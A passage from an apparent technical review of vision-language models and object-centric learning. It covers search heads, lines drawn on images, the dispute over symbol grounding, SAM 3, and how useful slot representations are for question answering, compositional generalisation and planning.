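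Haputhanthri and colleagues found that Molmo's attention moves from object to object as it writes their coordinates. The centre of attention matched the written coordinates most closely in layer 19. When they replaced the attention map for one object with the map for another, the model became more likely to write the second object's coordinates, and this effect also peaked in layer 19. They call the attention heads that produce this movement "search heads". Qwen2.5-VL has similar heads. Cutting even a few of these off from the image lowered its performance substantially, while cutting off randomly chosen heads made little difference.

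Swapping attention maps also shows how Molmo tracks its progress while counting. When the researchers moved its attention ahead to a later object, the model continued from there and skipped the objects in between. It resumed where it had left off, without recounting, when they moved its attention back to an earlier object. Molmo seems to track the farthest object it has reached rather than each object it has counted.

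One experiment tested whether pointing prevents binding errors by training Qwen2.5-VL in two ways. One version learned to give the answer directly, while the other learned to write the coordinates, shape and colour of each object first. Both became almost perfect at detecting a single target among 50 objects. On images with several targets, which should have been easier, only the pointing version remained accurate. The direct version had therefore probably learned a statistical regularity of the training images instead of how to search.

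In the counting task, the training images contained at most ten objects and the test images 11 to 15. The pointing version counted the test objects well, while the direct version's accuracy dropped to zero. The direct version may have failed partly because its training included no answers above ten. That explanation does not apply to the search task, where the correct answer for an image with a target was "true" in both training and testing.

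The coordinates helped the model, which did worse when it wrote dots in their place or described each object before giving its coordinates. A position distinguishes two objects that both fit the description "a green triangle". This may be why the models of 2024 still made errors when they described the objects one by one.

Pointing was less successful on photographs. It still helped with counts above ten, but both versions struggled even with the smaller counts they had trained on. The method also needs training examples with every point written out, which Haputhanthri and colleagues consider impractical for a broad range of tasks. They tested it only on fairly small models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters.

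### Lines drawn on the image

Positions can also be marked on the image itself, without training the model. In *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning*, Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) drew three horizontal lines across each picture, numbered the four bands, and told the model to scan them in order. The table gives results for flat synthetic scenes, with 10 to 20 objects for counting and 20 to 50 for search. Counting scores are percent accuracy. The search score combines accuracy on images with and without the target, so a model that always answers "no" scores 0.

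| Model | Counting, plain | Counting, lines | Search, plain | Search, lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 38.8 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.5 | 10.7 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.8 | 40.8 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Telling GPT-4o to think step by step, without adding the lines, helped less than the lines did on every task. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o counted correctly in 16.9 percent of plain images, 19.1 percent of images with unnumbered bands and 31.6 percent of images with numbered bands. A full grid was hardly better than no lines.

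However, some of the improvement in counting may not come from better perception. With the lines, Qwen2.5-VL counted correctly in 45 percent of scenes with 12 objects, 59 percent with 16 and 77 percent with 20, but only 13 percent with 14 and 10 percent with 18. Counting should not become easier as objects are added, but 12, 16 and 20 are multiples of four, so the model may often have assumed that each of the four bands held the same number. GPT-4o's results do not have this pattern.

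The benefit was also smaller on photographs. GPT-4o's counting accuracy rose from 29.8 to 35.7 percent, while Qwen2.5-VL's fell from 18.9 to 17.3 percent.

### Heads that link words to scenes

A model that wrongly reports a yellow X may still connect "yellow" with the right colour and "X" with the right shape, so binding errors do not show whether a model's words are grounded. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied how words can become linked to what they describe during ordinary training.

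In one study, researchers trained small language models from scratch on transcripts of conversations with young children, which include notes on what is happening, such as "takes book from mother". Every word had two tokens, one for its use in these notes and one for its use in speech. The "book" in a note and the "book" in speech were initially as different as any two words, so the models had to learn the connection.

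The test compares how strongly the model expects a spoken word after a matching scene and after a different one:

gain = log P(word | matching scene) − log P(word | different scene).

For example, a child in the scene asks for a new book and then says "I love this". If the model gives "book" a probability of 0.10 as the next spoken word, but only 0.02 when the scene mentions a toy instead, the gain is log(0.10/0.02) ≈ 1.6. Wu and colleagues averaged this gain over 100 nouns, each with ten sentence frames and 99 mismatched scenes.

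The gain grew steadily in transformers and in Mamba-2, a newer type of network, but barely appeared in LSTMs, an older type. Wu and colleagues suggest that the LSTMs failed because they compress the text into a running summary and cannot look up an earlier word by its content. Compression alone cannot be the reason, since Mamba-2 also compresses the text into a running summary.

A model could get a positive gain by learning only which tokens tend to occur together. Early in training, words whose two tokens often appeared close together had larger gains. This relationship later weakened in the transformers and Mamba-2 while the gain kept rising, so co-occurrence does not fully explain the gain.

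In a 12-layer transformer, the link between scene tokens and spoken words depended on attention heads in the middle layers, called aggregate heads. These heads carry information from the scene token to the position just before the spoken word. After 20,000 training steps, the average surprisal (−log P) of the correct word was 4.77. Switching off the aggregate heads raised it to 5.62, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads gave 4.76.

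The notes in the transcripts are still words people wrote, so this experiment shows a link between two sets of word tokens. A second experiment, with dialogues about photographs, is more relevant to grounding because its scene tokens were patch vectors from DINOv2, which had learned from images alone. The team made mismatched scenes by using an image generator to paint over the object. The gain was smaller but still grew during training. At the end of training, switching off the aggregate heads raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, while switching off random heads raised it to 8.11. The team found similar attention patterns in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a full-sized vision-language model, but did not test whether its answers depend on them.

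### The dispute over grounding

Wu and colleagues consider these heads an example of grounding in Harnad's sense, because they link a word causally to what it stands for. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, disagree. They argue that people have already grounded the text that models learn from, by perceiving things, acting on them and being accountable to other speakers for what they assert. A model learns patterns in this text and people then interpret its output, so language models bypass the grounding problem without solving it. On this account, hallucinations are unavoidable because a model has no independent access to the world and cannot distinguish a plausible sentence from a true one.

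Floridi and colleagues apply the same argument to images. A photograph is a representation that people made with a device, so a model that connects "Paris" with certain pixels only connects one representation with another. But light from the object causes the photograph, just as it causes the image on a retina, and Harnad's proposal starts from such projections. Floridi and colleagues reply that a digital file lacks the continuous experience, bodily action and social setting of human perception, and they think robots fall short for similar reasons.

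The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether grounding requires experience. If it does, no discovery about attention heads could show that a model's words are grounded. Floridi and colleagues also write that a partial solution would need a system with its own causal connections to the world, such as a robot or an image model. That makes it harder to see why these systems do not count as even a partial solution.

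Coelho Mollo and Millière do not require experience for grounding. They distinguish five kinds of link that researchers call grounding: links to things in the world, to the senses, to other words, to a conversation partner's understanding and to stored knowledge. Their "vector grounding problem" concerns only the first, which they call reference. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) summarises their two conditions for reference. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and it must have a history of selection that gives it the function of carrying that information. A tree's rings meet only the first condition, because they carry information about the tree's age without having that function.

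Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some language models meet both conditions, especially those fine-tuned using people's judgements of their answers. On this view, a model doesn't need images to have the right history, and receiving them doesn't guarantee it. The aggregate heads in the photograph experiment plausibly meet both conditions, since they carry information about the pictured object and training strengthened them because this information improved the predictions. Whether predicting the next word is the right kind of selection is open to dispute.

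Floridi and colleagues object that any such tracking depends on the grounding that people have already put into the text. Rhee accepts that reference in language models would be borrowed, but points out that people also borrow it when they refer to Napoleon, whom they have never perceived. Rhee thinks reference involves more than a single tie between a word and a thing, including abilities such as distinguishing Paris in France from Paris in Texas, accepting corrections and keeping to the topic. Rhee thinks training can turn traces of these abilities in human language into stable numerical structure, though not into human understanding.

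An earlier reply, *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), asks what referential grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière deliberately treat reference and understanding as separate questions. A model's words could refer to things even if the model did not understand them, which would answer Harnad's question about meaning but not whether the model has a mind.

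Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, suggest that meaning can come from structure that words share with images and other kinds of data. Networks trained separately on text and on pictures arrange their concepts in similar ways. In one experiment they cite, a system matched pictures to ten category names by comparing these arrangements, without any paired examples, and was right 51.1 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance. The arrangements are similar, they argue, because people encounter mountains and trails together, so the words "mountain" and "trail" occur together in text and the objects appear together in photographs. They think such patterns can give words their meaning if the world caused the patterns in the right way.

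Ramidi and Scharp use this to answer a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. In it, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus cannot understand a message about a coconut because it has never seen one. Ramidi and Scharp reply that an octopus with a camera could work out which words go with which things by comparing the arrangement of its pictures with the arrangement of the islanders' words. But the camera gives the octopus the contact with the world that it originally lacked. Matching the two arrangements lets the words take their reference from the pictures, but does not explain how the pictures came to refer to anything.

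Ramidi and Scharp reject the stronger idea that the shared structure represents reality at its most fundamental level. The word "dragon" has much the same neighbours in English and Portuguese, even though dragons don't exist. They also acknowledge that some of the similarity may come from the methods that produce the vectors, or from cameras and microphones designed around human senses.

The similarities between concepts alone can also fail to determine what a word means. If two concepts have the same similarities to all the others, a system can swap their names without changing the overall structure, much as a driving network can confuse pedestrians with red lights and still stop for both. The system then needs at least one example that pairs a name with the right object to tell which is which.

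## Supervised segmentation models and the usefulness of separated objects

Most of the methods described so far learn to find objects without human-drawn outlines. Since 2023, models trained on millions of outlined objects have been able to segment a very wide range of photographs. If these models have solved the problem, research on finding objects without labels needs another justification. Researchers usually argue that separate object vectors make later tasks easier, and several studies have compared such vectors with ordinary image features.

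### Segmenting what the user asks for

Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM) outlines whatever the user points at. *Prompt Engineering in Segment Anything Model* (2025) describes its three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into features, a prompt encoder does the same for a click or a box, and a small decoder combines the two into masks. Meta trained SAM on 11 million images. The model is class-agnostic, meaning it outlines things without naming them. SAM 2 added a memory that carries masks through a video. *The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* (2025) notes that users still had to supply a click, a box or a rough mask.

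The next version, *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025), takes a short noun phrase such as "striped cat", or a box around one example, and returns a separate mask for every match. Each of the model's learned query vectors proposes one object and estimates the probability that the object matches the phrase, assuming the picture contains a match. A separate token estimates the probability that the picture contains a match, and the model multiplies the two probabilities.

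Suppose the phrase is "red apple" and a query matches a red ball with probability 0.8. If the picture contains no apple and the token gives a probability of 0.05 that a red apple is present, the ball's score is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. The token can use the whole picture to recognize what is present, which leaves the queries to locate it.

For video, a tracker predicts where the known masks have moved, a detector searches each frame from scratch for matches, and the system pairs the two sets by how much they overlap, measured as intersection over union (IoU).

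Much of the work went into the training data. One model suggested noun phrases for a picture and another proposed masks. People then checked whether each mask was good and whether any object was missing, and corrected the failures. After people had checked 4.3 million pairs of pictures and phrases, the team trained language models to take over many of these checks, which roughly doubled the pace of annotation. The collection has 52 million masks for 4 million different phrases. The automatic process alone produced another 1.4 billion masks.

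SAM 3 reached an average precision of 48.8 on LVIS, the dataset with many kinds of object, without training on it, compared with 38.5 for the best earlier system. According to the description of *SAM 3.1 Core ML (FP16)*, a converted copy of the model, SAM 3 reaches 75 to 80 percent of human performance on Meta's own benchmark. SAM 3.1, which Meta released on March 27, 2026, is faster because it processes all tracked objects together instead of one at a time.

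### What a prompt leaves undecided

A stack of chairs can be one object or several, depending on the task. With SAM 3, the user chooses by asking for "chair" or "stack of chairs", so a robot using it would need another component to decide what to ask for. The phrase itself may also be ambiguous. Carion and colleagues mention "mouse", which can mean an animal or a device, and "mirror", which may or may not include the frame. They collected test annotations from three experts and allowed more than one valid answer.

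What counts as an object for the model also depends on what annotators have outlined. On new kinds of images, the automatic check of mask quality worked well without further training, but the check for missing objects needed more human labels. *Adapting Segment Anything Model 3 for Concept-Driven Lesion Segmentation in Medical Images* (2026) describes prompting the model with the word "lesions" or with one boxed example.

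Greff and colleagues argued in 2020 that possible objects are too varied for anyone to annotate. For ordinary photographs, 52 million masks largely overcome this objection, but it still holds for data from an unfamiliar sensor, where nobody has drawn outlines.

### The case that object discovery is done

In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) argue that segmentation models have largely achieved the goal of slot methods. They compared the two approaches on the synthetic MOVi collections, which the segmenters had not been trained on. The models compared included FT-DINOSAUR, the Didolkar team's version of DINOSAUR with a fine-tuned encoder, and HQES, a class-agnostic segmenter.

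| Model | Foreground ARI, MOVi-C | Mean best overlap, MOVi-C | Foreground ARI, MOVi-E | Mean best overlap, MOVi-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOSAUR | 67.0 | 34.5 | 71.1 | 24.2 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | 73.3 | 44.2 | 71.1 | 29.9 |
| HQES | 79.3 | 65.4 | 87.2 | 63.8 |
| SAM | 79.7 | 73.5 | 84.7 | 69.7 |

Scale alone does not explain the difference. HQES trained on 151,000 images and the slot models on 118,000, and the slot models' encoders had already been pretrained on over a million more. But people had outlined the objects in HQES's training images.

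Given good masks, Rubinstein and colleagues say, researchers should ask what separated objects are good for. Their own test, OCCAM, concerns image classifiers that rely on misleading backgrounds. It needs no training and works as follows:

1. A segmenter or a slot model divides the picture into masks.
2. For each mask, the system paints everything else grey, crops the picture around the object and enlarges it.
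3. CLIP, the network trained to match images with captions, encodes each of these pictures separately.
4. The system chooses one mask as the main object and classifies only that picture.

Rubinstein and colleagues tried two ways of making the choice in step 4. The automatic way uses the uncertainty of five CLIP models about what each picture shows. The other picks the mask that gives the correct class the highest probability, so it requires knowing the correct class in advance. They use it to measure how good the masks are, not as a practical method.

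The table shows accuracy in percent. Waterbirds contains land and sea birds pasted onto land and sea backgrounds, and its score is for the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy. ImageNet-9 contains objects on backgrounds from other classes. The part of ImageNet-D used here contains generated pictures of objects in odd places, such as plates in a swimming pool.

| Masks | Choice of mask | Waterbirds | ImageNet-9 | ImageNet-D |
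|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 83.6 | 91.9 | 17.6 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | Automatic | 83.8 | 84.0 | 52.4 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | Using the answer | 92.1 | 93.8 | 57.7 |
| HQES | Automatic | 86.8 | 88.6 | 60.4 |
| HQES | Using the answer | 96.0 | 95.2 | 68.0 |

HQES gives better results than FT-DINOSAUR in every comparison. On ImageNet-D, the improvement over plain CLIP is very large even with automatic mask selection, although the paper's main results put plain CLIP at 23.5 instead of 17.6. On ImageNet-9, however, automatic selection makes the classifier perform worse than it does without masks.

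The headline results all use the answer. They include a score of 78.5 on ImageNet-D with a stronger encoder, which the paper compares with 73.3 for the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5. That comparison is unfair because LLaVA was not given the answer. On Waterbirds, at least, using the answer does not seem to inflate the score much, since the true masks of the birds gave 96.7, close to the 96.0 in the table.

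Masking can also show how much of a model's failure is due to the background. CounterAnimals contains photographs of animals in their usual surroundings and in unusual ones, and CLIP was 15.0 points less accurate on the unusual ones. With the backgrounds painted grey, the gap was still 8.5 points, so more than half of the original gap probably comes from other differences between the photographs.

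### Continuing without labels

Researchers who still work on unsupervised discovery mostly defend it as a goal in itself. *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery* (Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2026) tests only unsupervised methods because the field originally set out to find objects without supervision. Rubinstein and colleagues reply that infants don't learn from still images alone, but also use motion and depth. This supports learning from video, as SAVi++ does, but not from object outlines, which infants don't receive.

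*Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA* (2026) takes a middle position. Its system uses masks only during training, which focuses on learning a good vector for each object. The paper justifies this on the grounds that nobody has managed to learn the division into objects and the vectors together on natural images. OCEBO, which learned to find objects in COCO photographs starting from random weights, is at least a partial exception.

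The scores of unsupervised methods have also kept rising. *Semantic Slots for Video Object-Centric Learning* (2026) reports an ARI on YouTube-VIS 39.8 points above the best earlier method that carries slots from frame to frame. But in *Rethinking Object-Centric Representations in the Era of Foundational Segmentation Models*, Rubinstein's group asked for tasks where slots are a better choice than a segmenter, and a higher score does not identify such a task.

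### Answering questions from seven slots

In an early test of usefulness, Andrea Dittadi and colleagues (2022) trained unsupervised object models on synthetic scenes and measured how well a predictor could read each object's properties from the learned vectors. The vectors generally remained useful when one object had an unfamiliar colour, texture or shape. When a change such as cropping affected the whole scene, the results varied considerably between models. These models predate the slot methods built on pretrained features, so the study could not show whether slots improve on such features.

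More recent studies use visual question answering, in which a model answers a written question about a picture. In a 2025 study, Amir Mohammad Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to choose from a fixed list of answers. *Lost in the Slots* argues that we can learn little from this about models that have to answer freely.

Singh and colleagues instead connected slots to pretrained language models. They first trained a small network to translate the slots into the language model's format, then trained both the network and the language model on 665,000 examples of instructions and answers. This took about a day on eight graphics processors for the slowest slot models. The baseline gave the language model all 196 patch vectors from DINOv2, while the slot models gave it only 7 vectors. The table shows accuracy in percent with Phi-2, a language model of about 3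 billion parameters, and slots from DINOSAUR with DINOv2 features.

| Task | Random noise as image | 7 slots | 196 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions (VQAv2) | 44.7 | 63.8 | 71.2 |
| Is this object present? (POPE) | 64.9 | 81.8 | 82.0 |
| Unusual textures and backgrounds (OOD-CV) | 51.0 | 53.9 | 58.0 |
| Choosing the correct caption (SugarCrepe) | 49.4 | 76.0 | 82.1 |
| Pairs that defeat guessing (NaturalBench) | 0.4 | 3.4 | 8.4 |

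Seven slots are enough to tell whether an object is present, but not to match the patches on the other tasks. Singh and colleagues call slots competitive on unusual images, but the slots beat random noise by less than 3 points on that task, while the patches beat it by 7. With a larger language model, Qwen2-7B, the slots did better on this task, scoring 56.7 against 58.4 for the patches. With both language models, the slots fell behind on captions and paired images, which test whether a model connects attributes and relations with the right objects, the ability slots should improve.

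*Lost in the Slots* reports similar results with newer slot models and language models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The largest gap between patches and slots was in locating the object that a phrase describes. On one such test with the language model Vicuna-7B, patches scored 67.4 and the best slot model scored 45.1. Larger language models widened the gap.

Having too few slots explains only a small part of this. Increasing FT-DINOSAUR's slots from 7 to 144 raised its score on POPE from 82.3 to 83.2, while the patches scored 86.8.

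### Better masks, worse answers

FT-DINOSAUR finds objects more accurately than DINOSAUR but often answers questions less accurately. In Singh and colleagues' tests, its mean best overlap on COCO was 36.1, compared with 28.4 for DINOSAUR with the same kind of features, but its accuracy on VQAv2 was 61.0, compared with DINOSAUR's 63.8. Across four models, the rank correlation between mask quality and accuracy was −0.2. Four models are too few to establish a negative relationship, but there is no sign that models with better masks answer more accurately.

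*Lost in the Slots* explains why with an experiment that separates the effect of the masks from that of the vectors. The researchers kept each model's masks but replaced every slot with the plain average of the DINOv2 patch vectors under its mask. In the table, MME measures general perception, CV-Bench consists of questions that often depend on spatial relations, and the last column shows how often a simple predictor could identify an object's category from its vector.

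| Masks from | Object vector | MME | CV-Bench (%) | Category (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOSAUR | Slot | 1510 | 56.5 | 62.8 |
| DINOSAUR | Average of patches | 1537 | 56.2 | 62.8 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | Slot | 1436 | 55.5 | 49.1 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | Average of patches | 1614 | 58.5 | 61.2 |

With averaged patches, the better masks lead to better answers. FT-DINOSAUR's own slots lose that advantage because they store less about each object. A better segmentation score therefore helps if the object vectors are equally good, but comparisons between finished models mix the effects of the masks and the vectors. Averaging is also a simple way to use masks from a segmenter, although the experiment didn't include SAM or HQES.

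A correct answer may not come from the right slot either. Singh and colleagues designed a score to check this. For each correct answer, they found the slots that influenced it most, combined their masks and measured the IoU with the objects the question was about. Wrong answers count as 0. Their own slot model answered 67.6 percent of the questions correctly but scored only 13.9. Information about an object had presumably spread into other slots, although the method of measuring influence is approximate.

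Even dense features may benefit from some selection. In another experiment, *Lost in the Slots* used a detector to find the objects mentioned in each question and blacked out everything else. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose from 78.7 to 81.9 percent on POPE and from 79.3 to 80.2 percent on CV-Bench. The improvement on POPE is hard to interpret because if the object in question is absent, the detector may find nothing, and the resulting black image would reveal the answer. CV-Bench is less open to this objection, but the gain there is under a point.

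### New combinations at equal compute

Slots do better on the narrower task of handling new combinations of familiar properties. Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, which extended a 2025 workshop paper. In their version of ClevrTex, shape, size and material define 192 possible objects. They reserved 20 percent of these objects for testing and trained on scenes made from 80, 40 or 20 percent of them. They did the same with MOVi-C and, using smaller shares, with Super-CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated vehicles. Each training set had 40,000 images, with about 42 questions per image.

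The baseline was again DINOv2, with 256 patch vectors. The slot model was DINOSAUR, with DINOv2 features and 7 slots. A transformer with two or five layers learned to answer the questions. The table shows its percent accuracy on the reserved objects.

| Training objects | Patches, 2 layers | Slots, 2 layers | Patches, 5 layers | Slots, 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClevrTex, 80% | 69.5 | 76.5 | 85.4 | 82.5 |
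| ClevrTex, 20% | 50.0 | 55.6 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
| Super-CLEVR, 10% | 60.9 | 60.6 | 68.1 | 64.6 |
| Super-CLEVR, 1% | 49.7 | 50.9 | 51.7 | 52.1 |
| MOVi-C, 80% | 57.5 | 58.5 | 60.0 | 59.2 |
| MOVi-C, 20% | 51.4 | 53.0 | 54.0 | 54.0 |

Slots clearly outperform patches with the small transformer on ClevrTex. The largest gain, 12.3 points, came from training on 40 percent of the objects. With the larger transformer, patches do better when training is varied, and otherwise the two are practically equal.

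But processing 256 vectors takes much more computation than processing 7. In the easiest Super-CLEVR setting, the patches needed 1.5 times as much computation as the slots to match them, and were 3.5 points ahead with three times as much. With little computation, the slots were better throughout. The slots also needed fewer images. On MOVi-C with the most varied training, the larger transformer did better with patches only when it had all 40,000 images.

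Kapl and colleagues also compressed the patches to 7 vectors with a learned attention layer, so that both versions used about the same amount of compute. On ClevrTex, with the larger transformer and the most varied training, this lowered the patches' accuracy from 85.4 to 78.9 percent, below the slots' 82.5 percent. Slots were more accurate in most of these equal-compute comparisons, but on Super-CLEVR the compressed patches were slightly ahead in two of the three settings.

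The comparison counts only the computation used by the question-answering transformer and leaves out the training of the slot model. Kapl and colleagues trained a new slot model for each set of images, so it had already adapted to those scenes, while DINOv2 had not. This training might add relatively little computation in an application used for a long time, but leaving it out makes the comparison less equal than it looks.

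They also replaced the image with a list of every object's true properties. A transformer given this list reached almost 100 percent on new ClevrTex objects after varied training, but struggled to reach 80 percent after training on only a fifth of the objects. So even perfect separation does not guarantee generalisation. The theoretical guarantees for new combinations concern recovering the right slots, and a reasoner given the right slots can still fail.

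### Planning with slots

In control, a system can use slots to predict the results of its actions. Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026), in *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, tested this mainly on PushT, a flat simulated task in which a round agent pushes a T-shaped block into a given position. A world model learns from recorded examples how each slot changes after an action. To plan, the system tries 300 sequences of actions in the model and scores each by how far the predicted slots are from those of the goal picture:

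J = (1/K) Σ_k ‖ẑ_k − z_k,goal‖²,

where K is the number of slots. It keeps the best 30, generates new sequences similar to them, and repeats this 30 times. Every world model in the study had the same planning budget.

To vary slot quality, the team saved SlotContrast, the video model with a contrastive loss, at several points in its training and built a world model on each version. Planning success rose with foreground ARI (correlation 0.96) and mean best overlap (0.94), but the gains levelled off once the slots separated the objects well. Longer training may have improved the vectors as well as the masks, so the correlations do not show that better masks alone caused the gains.

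The next table shows the percentage of goals reached with SlotContrast and with VideoSAUR, whose slots mixed objects with the background. "Position" is an extra input containing the agent's own state. "Hidden slots" means that the world model was also trained to predict one slot from the others.

| Slots from | Slots only | With position | With position and hidden slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast | 84.7 | 85.3 | 82.7 |
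| VideoSAUR | 74.7 | 73.3 | 85.3 |

Both additions were necessary with the poor slots, but neither was with the good ones. Each figure comes from three runs of 50 goals, so differences of one or two points mean little. SlotContrast also used newer DINOv3 features, which may account for part of its 10-point lead.

In a second task, a simulated robot arm moved a cube. Segmentation scores were a worse guide there because they mostly reflected the large arm instead of the small cube. Success was also easier to achieve, since random actions moved the cube to its goal 48 percent of the time.

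Nazirjonov and colleagues then tested the models on altered scenes without retraining them. When objects in PushT had new colours, the slot model kept the highest success rate. The success rate of DINO-WM, which predicts all the DINOv2 patches, fell only moderately, while LeWM, which learns a single vector for the scene without pretrained features, failed badly. In the cube task, the slot model and DINO-WM were about equally robust. Most of the robustness therefore seems to come from the pretrained features, with slots adding a little in PushT. No model was robust to changes in an object's shape, which alter how it moves when pushed.
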